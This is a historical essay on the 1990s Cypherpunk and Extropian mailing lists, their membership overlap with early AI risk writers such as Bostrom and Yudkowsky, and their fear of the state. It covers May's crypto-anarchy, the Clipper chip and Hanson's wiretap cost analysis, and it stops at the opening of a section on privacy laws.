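# Cypherpunk and Extropian Fear of the State in Early Thinking about AI Risk

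## The Cypherpunks, the Extropians and the early AI risk writers

The Cypherpunks and the Extropians were two internet mailing lists of the 1990s, both with roots in California, whose members argued about what new technology would do to government, money and the human body. The Cypherpunks wanted ordinary people to have strong encryption, so that no government could read their mail or track their payments. The Extropians were transhumanists who hoped to use science to escape ageing, death and the limits of the human brain, and their published principles were strongly libertarian. Some people belonged to both lists.

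Several writers who later warned that advanced AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity were on the Extropians mailing list in their early years. The best known are Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Their libertarian surroundings may have shaped how they thought about AI risk. People with that background would expect the threat to come from government, and might overlook the private company building the machine. Testing this explanation first requires establishing who was on which list, and when.

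### The Cypherpunks and their tools

Eric Hughes, a mathematician, and Timothy May, a physicist who had retired from Intel, called the first Cypherpunk meetings in 1992. Correcting someone else's account, May (1999) added in *Re: Cypherpunks @ssz.com* that Hugh Daniel did much of the work to set up the mailing list and that John Gilmore hosted it on his machine, toad.com. The list opened in October 1992. Eighteen months later, in *Level of Discourse on the Cypherpunks List*, May (1994) counted more than 700 names on it and described it as an anarchy, with no votes, board or charter. The Cypherpunks therefore had no official doctrine, and any statement about what they believed generalises from individual posts, a great many of them by May.

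Most of what they discussed rests on public-key encryption. In older systems the sender and the receiver shared one secret key, which they had to exchange safely beforehand. In a public-key system each person has two mathematically linked keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key, which the owner never gives out, can unscramble it, so two strangers can write to each other in secret. The owner can also apply the private key to a message to produce a digital signature, and anyone with the public key can check that nobody else could have produced it. Signatures prove that two messages came from the same person without revealing who that person is, so even someone using a pseudonym can build a reputation.

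Encryption hides what a message contains but not who sent it. To hide the sender, the Cypherpunks used anonymous remailers, computers that accepted a message, removed the sender's address and passed it on. A careful user sent mail through a chain of remailers and wrapped it in one layer of encryption for each, so that every operator learned only the previous and next stops.

Digital cash hides who made a payment, much as a remailer hides who sent a message. When a customer pays by bank card, the bank sees every purchase. In the 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum found a way to prevent this. The customer picks a serial number and disguises it with a secret random factor. The bank signs the disguised number and debits the account. The customer then removes the factor, which leaves a valid bank signature on a number the bank has never seen. When a shop deposits this "coin", the bank can check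 that the signature is its own and that nobody has spent the coin before, but it cannot tell who withdrew it. *R.I.P. Cypherpunks* (Rodger, 2001), an obituary for the list, recalled members' talk of "black nets" that would combine encryption, remailers and digital cash into a worldwide black market. May predicted, and hoped, that untraceable communication and payment would make much of government unworkable, a result he called crypto anarchy.

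Many of the members joined to oppose a specific government proposal, the Clinton administration's Clipper chip. The chip would have introduced key escrow, a system that keeps copies of people's encryption keys so that the government can decrypt their messages. (Rodger dates the proposal to 1992, but Clinton took office only in January 1993.) By Rodger's account, hundreds of programmers came to the list, and some of them built tools. Lance Cottrell, then a graduate student in San Diego, joined to fight Clipper and went on to write Mixmaster, a remailer that fixed many of the weaknesses of earlier ones. Businesses also fought the chip, arguing that foreign competitors would be free to sell products without it.

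### The Extropians

The Extropians started with a magazine. In 1988, Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to Los Angeles, and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow printed fifty copies of the first issue of *Extropy*, a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, dates the e-mail list to 1991 and the first conference to 1994. The programmer Hal Finney (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, recalled joining the list in August 1991.

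Unlike the Cypherpunks, the Extropians had a creed. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) set out five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, meaning order that arises without a planner, as prices do in a market. More expected society to move away from democracy, as well as from tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism, towards "a polycentric system of distributed power". He promised to resist anyone who used state coercion to decide which self-experiments were safe. He also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same sentence refused to let caution stifle progress.

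It is unclear how many subscribers believed all this. In the thread *The Extropian Principles*, the economist Robin Hanson, then at Caltech, questioned how far people on the list really held More's attitudes. He guessed that they mainly shared technical understanding and excitement about the future. Finney passed on a remark from the list that governments are also examples of spontaneous order, since everything that happens without a miracle is in some sense spontaneous. More can hardly have intended this conclusion. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) gave outsiders a simpler picture, reporting that the Extropians looked forward to "an end to the evils of big government and cellulite".

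The most important idea for the later history is the Singularity, the expected moment when smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable or transforms it very fast. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the term this meaning. Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about the idea when he joined the list. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced a web page whose "Interim Meaning of Life" was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible, and within two weeks he was outlining a pamphlet titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, answered him point by point. Finney wrote that some members used the word to mean a literally infinite rate of progress, while others meant a horizon beyond which people living earlier could not understand what came after. Yudkowsky's own version was runaway intelligence amplification, in which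 smarter minds build still smarter ones. Finney found the big picture plausible but doubted the date, because he thought AI had made almost no progress since the 1950s. Two years later Vinge joined the argument, in an exchange collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*.

The Singularity Institute grew out of this enthusiasm. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution to help bring about the Singularity, and a note he added later dates the institute's creation to July 2000. By the end of that year he was signing his posts as its research fellow (Yudkowsky, *Re: Clarification and limited apology*). The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known today for its warnings about AI.

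### How the lists overlapped, and what survives of them

In September 1993 a Cypherpunks reader was about to mute a tedious thread when he noticed that the command he needed worked only with the Extropians list's software. Cromwell (1993), in *Re: META: Re: a horrible conspiracy revealed!*, discussed sharing that software. Ray Cromwell, an engineering student, had developed it with Harry Shapiro to succeed an earlier program by Perry Metzger. Cromwell and Metzger were also on the Cypherpunks list. To cover costs, Cromwell planned for each Extropian to pay five to ten dollars a year for electronic money, which they would spend as postage on messages. The system might use Chaum's kind of electronic cash, so that the list's administrators could not track it.

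The interest the two groups most plainly shared was digital money. The Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993) carried an article by Finney on protecting privacy with electronic cash, a few pages after the roboticist Hans Moravec's "Pigs in cyberspace". In *Re: Crypto + Economics + AI = Digital Money Economies*, posted to the Cypherpunks list, Nick Szabo (1995) agreed with May that economics should guide the design of cryptographic protocols. He also told the list that more would appear in *Extropy* on his own idea, the smart contract, which is an agreement enforced by software and economic incentives. He recommended such contracts partly because they reduce people's dependence on law enforcement.

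The two lists shared readers, but fewer over time. May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, wrote that for most of 1993 the Extropians had posted more each day than the Cypherpunks. Complaints about noise followed, then ratings for posters and attempts at quotas, which May thought worse than the noise, and people left. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, which NetSurfer (1994) forwarded to Cypherpunks, showed 24 messages from 21 people in a week. Cypherpunks was then getting about 56 messages a day, judging from the serial numbers in MIT's archive of the list between late April and early June. By January 1996 May guessed that "perhaps a dozen or so" of his readers were still on the Extropians list, which is under 2 per cent of the 700 subscribers of 1994.

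The Extropians more or less started again in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server and More reposted the Principles because many newer subscribers had never seen them. Finney was already speaking of the "original" list as something separate. The public record also begins then. More (1996) wrote in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that no archive existed for the first five years. There were private copies, however. More (1996) wrote in *Re: Old Extropians Archives* that he had almost every message on floppy disks, and Hanson had many megabytes of his own. But the early list had admitted only paying members and had forbidden them to pass posts on, so publishing the copies would have required the consent of everyone concerned. When Yudkowsky heard that there was no archive, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria and jokingly threatened to shoot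 those responsible (Yudkowsky 1999, *Re: Nextropians*).

The gap is especially unfortunate for the history of ideas because there is no public archive for the years when May, Metzger and Cromwell were on the Extropians list. Evidence of what Extropians thought about government before the summer of 1996 has to come from their magazine, from memory, and from stray references on Cypherpunks. The evidence from 1996 onward is good. Giulio Prisco, in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, points to a public copy of the list for 1996 to 2003 and to an official archive from October 2003.

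### Who posted where

Published lists of famous members tend to repeat one another and seldom cite a post. Some of the names seem to have little support in the posts or in what members wrote about one another at the time.

Wei Dai, a programmer who later proposed a digital currency called b-money, is the clearest case of someone who was on both mailing lists. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists the threads he started on the Cypherpunks list from August 1994 to November 1998 and on the Extropians list from September 1997 to August 2003. (Its summary gives 1996 as the end of his Cypherpunks years, but its own entries continue to 1998.) In one week of September 1997, he asked the Cypherpunks whether an early ban on cryptography might be better for them than a late one, and started a thread on the Extropians list called "tunneling through the Singularity". *Re: Open Letter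 to Gina Miller* (Dai, 2002) directly confirms that he was on the Extropians list.

The evidence linking Finney, Szabo and Hanson to the two groups is firm for one and indirect for the other. In *Re: extortion via digital cash*, May (1996) recalled long discussions of digital cash on both lists and named all three men, along with the economist David Friedman. This places them in the debate but does not by itself show that each of them was on both lists. Prisco notes that More's 2014 tribute to Finney called him an "honored cypherpunk", and remembers Szabo as one of the cryptography experts on the Extropians list.

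It is uncertain whether Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, posted to the Extropian mailing list. Three of his books are on the reading list that More attached to the Principles, which shows that Extropians read him but not that he posted. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, was posting by the summer of 1996, when he objected in *Re: The Extropian Principles* to treating intelligence as a substance that one could have more of.

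The dates in the table come from confirmed posts or from the members themselves. A dash means there is no confirmed post, which doesn't prove that the person was absent.

| Person | Cypherpunks | Extropians | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy May | October 1992 to early 1997; again in August 1999 | Very active in 1993; gone by early 1994 | May's own posts |
| Hal Finney | Named in the digital cash debates, undated | August 1991 to at least May 2002 | Finney's own posts; May for Cypherpunks |
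| Nick Szabo | September 1995 | Remembered as a participant; wrote for the magazine | Szabo's own post; Turing Church for the Extropians |
| Wei Dai | August 1994 to November 1998 | September 1997 to August 2003 | Timelines Wiki; a post by Dai |
| Robin Hanson | Named in the digital cash debates, undated | July 1996 to at least September 1998; kept earlier posts | Hanson's own posts; May for Cypherpunks |
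| Eric Drexler | – | Books on the reading list; no confirmed post | Reading list in More |
| Anders Sandberg | – | July 1996 | Sandberg's own post |
| Nick Bostrom | – | From 27 September 1996 | A post signed by Bostrom |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | – | 18 November 1996 to at least December 2000 | Yudkowsky's own posts |

The dates suggest that May left the Extropians list before Yudkowsky joined, so the two are unlikely to have argued politics there. May wrote in January 1996 that he and Metzger had both left the Extropians by early 1994, and in June 1994 NetSurfer joked at May's expense about how quiet the list had become since he left. The earliest known post by Bostrom is Bostrom (1996), *Re: Darwinian extropy*, sent more than two and a half years after May's departure. It discusses the difference between a corporation and a superintelligence as a question of definition. Yudkowsky's earliest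 known post came seven weeks later, and Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, described himself that same month as a subscriber.

They could still have overlapped if the newcomers read the list before its archive began, or if May later came back. Yudkowsky is very unlikely to have read it that early. In 1999 he admitted he had thought the list was launched in 1996, a mistake that nobody who had been on it in 1993 would make, and in early 1994 he was fourteen. Bostrom left no such remark. In January 1996 May knew the state of the list only from what "sources" told him, which suggests he was not on it. He did return to Cypherpunks after leaving it. May (1997), in *My Departure, Moderation, and "Ownership of the List"*, explained that he had quit in protest at moderation, and two years later he was posting there again. He could also have returned to the Extropians later, but there is no sign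 that he did.

If May's politics reached the AI risk writers through the lists, they probably came second-hand. Finney was debating Yudkowsky within two weeks of Yudkowsky's first known post. Dai left the longest trail, from the Cypherpunks list to the Extropians list, then to SL4, a list about the Singularity that Yudkowsky started, and from 2009 to LessWrong, the forum where much of the later argument about AI took place.

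### The inheritance claim

The political explanation can now be put as four premises. Call the whole of it the inheritance claim.

1. The Cypherpunks, the Extropians and the early AI risk writers shared people.
2. Members of the two lists feared states and exempted private firms from the same suspicion.
3. Early AI risk writing did likewise, with the state as presumed villain and private developers and markets left unexamined.
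4. The lists were the cause of that pattern.

The claim depends on all four premises. The premise about shared people holds only in a weaker form, because the only confirmed posts by the two most influential AI risk writers are on the Extropians list, and they date from after the list was relaunched and its leading crypto-anarchist had left.

The premise that the lists distrusted government but exempted firms needs separate evidence for each part. Quotations against government are easy to find on either list, but they do not show that members exempted firms. Showing that requires evidence that members considered the question of private power and dismissed it, or had good reason to raise it and did not. The same standard applies to early AI risk writing.

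Causal influence is the hardest thing to establish. In 1999 Yudkowsky's signature on the Extropians list included the words "Voting for Libertarians", which is good evidence of his politics but very poor evidence of where he got them. Libertarians were more likely than other people to subscribe to such a list, and a technically minded American teenager could easily have read Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, both on More's reading list, before joining. Showing influence would require a view that changed after a writer encountered the list, or an argument recognisably taken from it.

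### Three ways for a state to be the villain

"Villain" is also too broad a term, because it covers three different roles. A state can cause a catastrophe through its weapons programme or its race with a rival, whatever its officials intended. It can misuse technology that works as designed, by turning it on its own people or on others. It can also be an unfit regulator, too ignorant, slow or heavy-handed to make a dangerous technology safer, so that its rules do more harm than good.

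These are different accusations, and a person can make one without the others. Someone can think drug regulators are incompetent without expecting them to start a plague. The fight over the Clipper chip was about misuse. Its opponents feared that the police would read their mail, not that the chip would malfunction and kill people. More's Principles are mostly about unfit regulation. He denied that any group of experts could understand and control something as complex as an economy, and he wanted individuals to judge the risks of self-experimentation for themselves. Neither position implies that a technological catastrophe would begin with a government. An AI risk writer who scorned regulators may therefore have had no view on whether a state or a company would build the AI that caused a catastrophe.

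The same three accusations apply to a private developer, which can release the system that causes the disaster, use a working system to gain power over others, or police itself poorly. More's trust in market prices is a reply to people who want experts to run an economy, and it does not address what a single firm might build and release.

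## Why crypto-anarchists saw the state as the main danger

In November 1993 Greg Downing, a reader of the Extropians list, observed that everyone there seemed to agree that government intervention was undesirable, but nobody discussed what Extropians should do about it. May (1993), in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, replied that he thought strong cryptography would make the power of the state decline, and "perhaps even collapse fairly abruptly". May sent this reply and a longer follow-up on 16 November. The list had no public archive at the time, but both messages survive because a website reprinted them in 1998 under the title of the manifesto he had attached.

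May also invited newcomers to join the Cypherpunks list, but warned them that not all its members were anarcho-capitalists, people who want markets to replace the state entirely. Many just cared about privacy, and others wanted to take power away from multinational corporations. Some members were therefore suspicious of big companies early on, though this suspicion played little part in May's own argument.

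### May's argument, step by step

May (1992) told the Cypherpunks that he had written *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in mid-1988 and had read it aloud at their founding meeting. He wrote it in an hour and modelled its style on the *Communist Manifesto*. It is a page of predictions, and the reasoning behind them is easier to follow in the posts from 1993.

May argued that encrypted messages, remailers and digital cash hide information that governments need to tax and regulate people. Officials can't tax a payment unless they know that it took place and who received it, and to regulate a trade they must know who is trading and under whose laws. May wrote that governments would struggle to tax, regulate or coerce people when they could not even tell which continent those people were on.

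His example was a customer choosing a lawyer. Bar associations in the United States made the records of bad lawyers hard for outsiders to get. A firm called "Reputations R Us" could sell those records from a Caribbean island, or from a network address with no known location. The customer would pay with a prepaid digital coupon good for one query, and remailers would hide who had asked. American officials would be unable to find anyone to enforce their rules against.

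May did not expect everyone to escape taxes this way. In *Crypto Anarchy, the Government, and the National Information Infrastructure*, which he posted to the Cypherpunks on 29 November, May (1993) conceded that someone who worked for Lockheed or behind the counter at Safeway would pay as much as before. But consultants, writers and sellers of information could hide much of their income. As word of this spread, May expected other people to stop supporting the tax system, with the national debt already at $5 trillion, and perhaps to revolt. His forecast of a "nearly total collapse" in the ability to tax therefore depends as much on envy and imitation as on cryptography.

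May thought the government could suppress strong cryptography only with police-state measures. Officials would have to outlaw unapproved encryption, inspect data packets on demand, strictly regulate telecommunications across borders and punish people merely for conspiring to use strong cryptography. He doubted that they could enforce such rules. Priests and lawyers had long had recognised rights to confidential conversation, and the police could hardly monitor every online role-playing game. Encrypted files are also hard to tell from compressed ones, and people can hide messages inside innocent files (steganography).

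May inferred that the government would try to make the network traceable. The Clinton administration was planning a National Information Infrastructure, popularly called the "data superhighway". In what he called his "biggest speculative leap", May predicted that every data packet on it would have to carry a "license plate", so that officials could trace packets to their senders and tax them, much as they charge trucks for using roads. He added that the operators might refuse access to anyone without a business licence, an approved encryption algorithm or a "tax stamp" on the data. May was arguing with Mike Godwin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that hoped to influence the plans from inside. He feared that the planners would co-opt anyone who tried. In another post that month, May asked whether people wanted networks run by the equivalent of the Postal Service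 or of FedEx.

The licence plates never arrived in the form May imagined, but internet packets carry numerical addresses, and a private internet provider can usually match an address to a customer when the police ask. May was right that governments would want traceability, but he expected them to build it into a public network. Much of that traceability came instead from the records of private companies, and in these essays he did not discuss their data collection as a separate danger.

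May was confident that the state would lose, but equally sure that people had to fight it. He probably meant that the state was certain to lose only in the long run, and that a crackdown could do great damage first.

### A phase change and the Singularity

May called the transition he expected a "crypto phase change" and contrasted it with the Singularity. In the second of his November posts to the Extropians, he argued that nothing is truly a singularity, and that history has discontinuities and phase changes but no infinite spikes. He expected cryptography to act like a seed crystal dropped into a supersaturated solution, which sets off a sudden change throughout the liquid. He admitted the comparison was awkward, since crystals are rigid and he expected people to gain freedom, as molecules do when a solid melts.

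He thought the change would probably involve many people, perhaps most of the population of America and Europe. For this reason he preferred it to Oceania, a plan for a libertarian colony at sea that list members were discussing. He thought an ordinary person might one day try a tax evasion scheme on a computer, but would not volunteer to "man the oars on a floating barge".

In Yudkowsky's version of the Singularity, the decisive event is the creation of a mind smarter than its makers, so it matters a great deal who builds it and how. No builder is that important in May's phase change. Once the tools exist, the outcome depends on how many people use them, and only a government willing to crack down could still prevent the change. A private laboratory that loses control of its product has no role in this story. This matters for the inheritance claim because the absence of such laboratories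 is poor evidence that May had considered and excused them.

### Order and law without a state

May's argument, if it works, shows only that the state would lose power. Whether anyone should welcome this depends on what would replace the state, and the Extropians had more to say about that. They took their principle of spontaneous order from economists such as Friedrich Hayek, and some extended it from markets to law. T. O. Morrow, who co-founded *Extropy* with More, wrote about "privately produced law" in the magazine in 1991.

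David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* gave the fullest account on More's reading list. Friedman imagined people hiring protection agencies much as they buy insurance. Fighting over their customers' disputes would cost the agencies money, so any two agencies would agree in advance on an arbitrator. Arbitrators would also compete, and the ones whose rules customers liked would get the business. Law would then emerge from contracts, with no legislature.

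May's posts describe parts of the same system. Traders whom no court could find would have to behave well to protect their reputations. Digital banks would hold both the drugs and the money until each side had delivered, which he thought would reduce violence. He also relied on customers to restrain private conduct. Replying to Godwin, he defended a shopkeeper's right to exclude people by race or sexuality, and expected offended customers to make the shopkeeper reconsider or put him out of business.

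The philosopher Robert Nozick had already raised a powerful objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that one protection agency would come to dominate each territory and in effect become a state. Friedman accepted that a few agencies might combine to rule everyone else, but hoped that having a great many of them would prevent this. Writers in this tradition therefore did consider private power, at least when it was backed by armed men, and they tended to worry about it once a firm began to resemble a government.

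It is unclear how many Cypherpunks wanted anything so radical. *Crypto Anarchy*, a chapter of May's guide to the list, calls libertarianism "undeniably the most represented ideology" there but also mentions a friend with quasi-socialist views. According to *Cypherpunk*, an entry in the *Internet Policy Review*'s glossary, members ranged from anarcho-capitalists to socialists. The entry also cites research by Isadora Hellegren, who found that Cypherpunks defined freedom by opposition to the state and did not ask the state to guarantee their privacy. Cypherpunks could share that definition and still disagree about whether the state should exist.

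### The Clipper chip

Seven months before May wrote about licence plates, the Clinton administration proposed something similar for telephones. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), issued on 16 April, described a "voluntary program" in which people could attach a scrambling device to an ordinary phone. The device contained the Clipper chip, which used Skipjack, a cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and kept secret.

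Under the scheme, each chip had its own identifier and secret key. Officials split the key in two and deposited the halves with different agencies, eventually the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. During a call, the chip also transmitted a "law enforcement access field", which contained the identifier and the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's secret key. Police with a court order could read the identifier, collect the two halves and decrypt the call. Hanson (1993), in *Can Wiretaps Remain Cost-Effective?*, pointed out that police could then decrypt any earlier recording from the same phone, as well as future calls. Even if a warrant covered only one month, the encryption would not limit police to calls from that month.

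Calling the scheme "voluntary" did not reassure opponents. The Attorney General planned to buy several thousand of the devices, and AT&T announced the same day that it would use the chips in its secure telephones. When asked whether the government might restrict other encryption by law, the White House left the question open and declined to say that Americans had a right to unbreakable encryption. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had already argued, in a classified 1992 report quoted in Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, for prohibiting any cryptography that the police could not decrypt in real time.

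People also had a logical reason to expect a ban on other encryption. Matt Blaze, then a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that people immediately asked why criminals would use a system the government had said it could decrypt. If criminals would not use it, escrow could help the police only when the alternatives were hard to get, so a government serious about the plan would have to restrict access to them.

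The proposal had little support outside government. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only 2 of the 320 public comments were favourable, and that 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip in a March 1994 poll. The Cypherpunks planned boycotts of AT&T, which shows they were willing to treat a private company as an opponent when it worked with the state. Yet AT&T had also joined a coalition of companies and privacy groups that wrote to President Clinton with concerns about the chip.

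The government made escrowed encryption an official standard in February 1994 anyway. A few months later Blaze found a way to defeat the access field. The receiving chip checked the field with a code only 16 bits long, so a user could generate random fields until one passed. The call would go through normally, but the police would find no usable key in the field.

Kehl and colleagues call this discovery the "final death blow" for the chip. Jarvis and Martin think it counted for little, since the government was still pursuing key escrow in 1997. They differ partly because the first judgment is about the chip and the second is about the policy, which could continue without it. In 1996 the administration proposed that trusted private firms hold the keys. It also let companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build key recovery into future products. More than fifty companies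 eventually joined an alliance to develop key recovery. Then the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to support key escrow, and in October 1997 the European Commission explicitly rejected it.

To find out what had ended the policy, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven officials, activists, executives and others involved. Most gave the most weight to industry's warning that foreigners would not buy products that the American government could decrypt. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Richard George of the NSA disagreed and credited court rulings. Only about a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached agreed to talk, and those who did were recalling events from more than twenty years before. Still, McConnell was at the centre of the decision, and his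 explanation fits the timing better than Blaze's discovery does.

This victory fit May's theory poorly. In a 1993 *Wired* article, he said he saw no chance of achieving crypto anarchy politically, and that it would happen technologically. But Microsoft and its allies won by lobbying. The free encryption program PGP, the Cypherpunks' favourite example of technology outrunning law, had "no impact at all" on the policy, according to Dorothy Denning, the computer scientist who was Clipper's best-known defender. The episode gave opponents of surveillance a practical reason to regard technology companies as allies, though they could do so without believing that companies were harmless.

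Later events also weaken May's claim that only police-state measures could beat encryption. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme for collecting data from large internet companies and another for covertly weakening commercial encryption. Jarvis and Martin note that the second programme's aims closely resembled those of key escrow. The agency could collect data where it was unencrypted, or tamper with the products that encrypted it, without banning anything or inspecting every packet.

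### Hanson's price for a wiretap

Robin Hanson, who later argued with Yudkowsky about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive, took part in this fight as an economist. Four weeks after the Clipper announcement, while working at NASA, he posted a paper on wiretaps to an online cryptography forum where he had shared earlier drafts. The next summer, the journal *Communications of the ACM* invited him to revise it. On 14 August, in *Seeking Clipper/Telephone Cost Estimates*, Hanson (1994) asked the Cypherpunks for current prices, explaining that as a first-year graduate student he had fallen behind on the subject. The message confirms that Hanson posted to the Cypherpunks list, which May's recollections alone could not establish.

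In the published version of *Can Wiretaps Remain Cost Effective?*, Hanson (1994) asked whether wiretaps were worth the cost of keeping them possible. He began with police spending in 1993, when police installed 904 taps on communications lines at an average of $57,256 each, or $51.7 million in all. Adding 55 per cent for spy agencies brought the total to about $80 million a year.

The benefit of wiretaps is what the police would have been willing to pay for them, minus what they did pay. On spending of $80 million a year, the benefit is $80 million if they would have paid twice as much, and $400 million if they would have paid six times as much. Hanson found it hard to imagine that the police would pay even six times the price, because they had easier suspects to pursue and substitutes such as informants, hidden microphones and searches of rubbish. He noted that 29 states allowed police wiretaps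 but did not use any in 1993.

Officials claimed much larger benefits, which Hanson put at about $1.2 billion a year using the FBI's figures for fines, recoveries and prevented losses. For the benefits to be that large, the police would have to be willing to pay $540 for each conversation they overheard, 17 times the going price. He also objected that money collected in fines should not be counted as an equal benefit to society, since somebody else has lost it.

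He weighed the benefit of wiretaps against the extra cost of Clipper chips, which was $3 each, or $424 million for one phone on every line in the country. Phone companies expected to spend $2.5 billion to $5 billion over four years to keep digital calls tappable, although the FBI had claimed that $300 million would cover the software. Software publishers estimated that export restrictions threatened foreign sales of $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Even his generous estimate of a $400 million benefit would be canceled out if phone costs rose by 0.25%. He concluded that wiretaps were probably not worth preserving.

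Hanson compares a one-time purchase of chips with benefits that recur every year. If a chip lasts five years, as he assumed in his 1993 version, the extra cost is about $85 million a year, well within the $400 million. His conclusion therefore depends on the costs to the phone network and from lost exports, and those estimates came largely from industries that opposed the policy. He also assumes that police budgets and incentives are about right. A department might spend too little on a wiretap that would prevent a rare disaster if it would get little credit for preventing it.

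Hanson mentioned abuses, including the FBI's wiretaps on members of Congress and Martin Luther King, but his main complaint was that the government was forcing phone users to subsidise a police tool without knowing what it was worth. He wanted phone companies to set a price for wiretaps and let police departments decide whether to buy them. May feared that the state would use surveillance to control people, while Hanson worried mainly that it would make people pay for wiretaps that might not be worth the cost. Both men opposed Clipper, so we can infer little from a person's opposition to it about which of these fears they held.

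### The crimes May conceded

In the manifesto, May conceded that many of the state's concerns were valid and predicted that encryption would enable "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion". He answered only that this would not halt the spread of crypto anarchy. That might be true, but it didn't justify helping crypto anarchy spread, as May was doing. He needed to argue that the benefits would outweigh these harms.

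Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, objected to May that anonymity sounded perfect for ransom notes, blackmail and terrorism, in an exchange that Elon University reproduces from Kelly's book *Out of Control* (1994). May replied with legitimate things people might want to hide, such as whistleblowing, confessions, dating advertisements and information about cryonics or do-it-yourself abortion. These are real benefits, but in this reply May did not weigh them against the harms. He wrote in *Crypto Anarchy* that several Cypherpunks who had thought the matter through were disturbed by its implications.

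One participant, Jim Bell, described an assassination market in detail in a mid-1990s essay. People would send digital cash to a prize fund for correctly predicting the date of a particular official's death, and a killer could win the prize by predicting a date and carrying out the murder that day. Nothing like this has become common, and websites that offered murder for cryptocurrency have mostly turned out to be frauds. But criminals now routinely extort cryptocurrency by encrypting victims' files and demanding payment for the key. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than $1 billion in such payments in 2023.

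The best defence of May's priorities is that governments killed tens of millions of their own people in the twentieth century, on a scale no private killer has approached. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, made the point more carefully in 1996 Senate testimony quoted by Jarvis and Martin. He said that democracies sometimes elect very bad people and normally manage to remove them, but that a government able to watch its opponents' every move might be the last one the country ever elected. This supports strong encryption as insurance against a future tyranny, but not making the present government unable to collect taxes or catch murderers. Someone could accept all of it and still think crypto anarchy a terrible idea.

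### Brin's case for mutual transparency

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, agreed that surveillance threatened freedom but rejected secrecy as the solution. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he asked readers to imagine two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can view them and can also watch what happens inside the police station. Brin thought that cameras and databases would spread no matter what anyone did, and that people could only choose who had access to them.

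Brin's argument challenges the core of May's. The anonymity that protects dissidents from the secret police also protects corrupt officials and companies with something to hide, who can usually afford better protection. Brin held that people stay free by holding the powerful to account, and that they can't do this without being able to see them. This reasoning applies to companies as much as to states.

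Mutual transparency has a weakness of its own, since being able to see someone does not give you power over him. In 1991 a bystander filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. Four officers were tried because of the tape, and a state jury convicted none of them, though a federal jury later convicted two. Brin could fairly reply that there would have been no trial without the tape. But the tape mattered only because courts could act on it, and a government that has stopped obeying courts will also refuse to let citizens watch the police station. Transparency therefore works best under governments that are already fairly decent, and May's argument is strongest under worse ones, where encryption remains useful.

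### What happened to taxes

May's clearest prediction was about tax, and it has not come true so far. He told Kelly that "long-term, this stuff nukes tax collection", and in 1988 he had expected the technology to be essentially unstoppable within about ten years. Strong encryption is now built into ordinary phones and web browsers. Yet American federal revenue was about 17 per cent of national income in both 1993 and 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

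May's starting point, that taxation depends on whether the state can see income, has held up well. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that for 2014 to 2016 people failed to report about 1 per cent of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports.

May overestimated how many people would choose to become invisible. Most workers remained employees, like the Lockheed employee in his example, and most shoppers went on using bank cards. Even Bitcoin, the most successful descendant of the Cypherpunks' digital cash ideas, keeps a public record of every payment, and many of its users buy it through exchanges that know their names. May had predicted that people would flock to untraceable money once they heard about it, but most preferred to leave their money with companies that report to the tax office. That counts against his prediction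 even if, as a defender could say, truly untraceable money has never had a fair trial on a large scale.

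## Credit bureaus, private databases and the case against privacy laws

The companies that report to the tax office also keep records for their own use. In the 1990s the best-known private files on Americans belonged to three credit bureaus, TRW, Equifax and TransUnion. A bureau collects reports from lenders on whether borrowers repaid, adds public records such as bankruptcies, and sells the result to businesses deciding whether to trust someone. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 limits what bureaus may report and to whom, and lets people see their files and dispute mistakes.

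Between 1995 and 1997 the Cypherpunks argued several times about whether the government should pass a data privacy law, which would limit what companies or individuals may record, keep or share about people. If members trusted companies in a way they did not trust the state, that trust should be visible in these arguments, which were directly about private power. In the surviving posts, members were often suspicious of companies, but most of those who spoke up opposed regulating them.

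### Companies' files as a threat

Fear of companies' files predated the list. In *Security Without Identification*, Chaum (1985) warned of a "dossier society" in which computers could infer people's habits, whereabouts and associations from ordinary purchases. He worried about both private and public organisations. They could build dossiers by matching their records with each other's, because they all identified a person by the same name, birth date or number.

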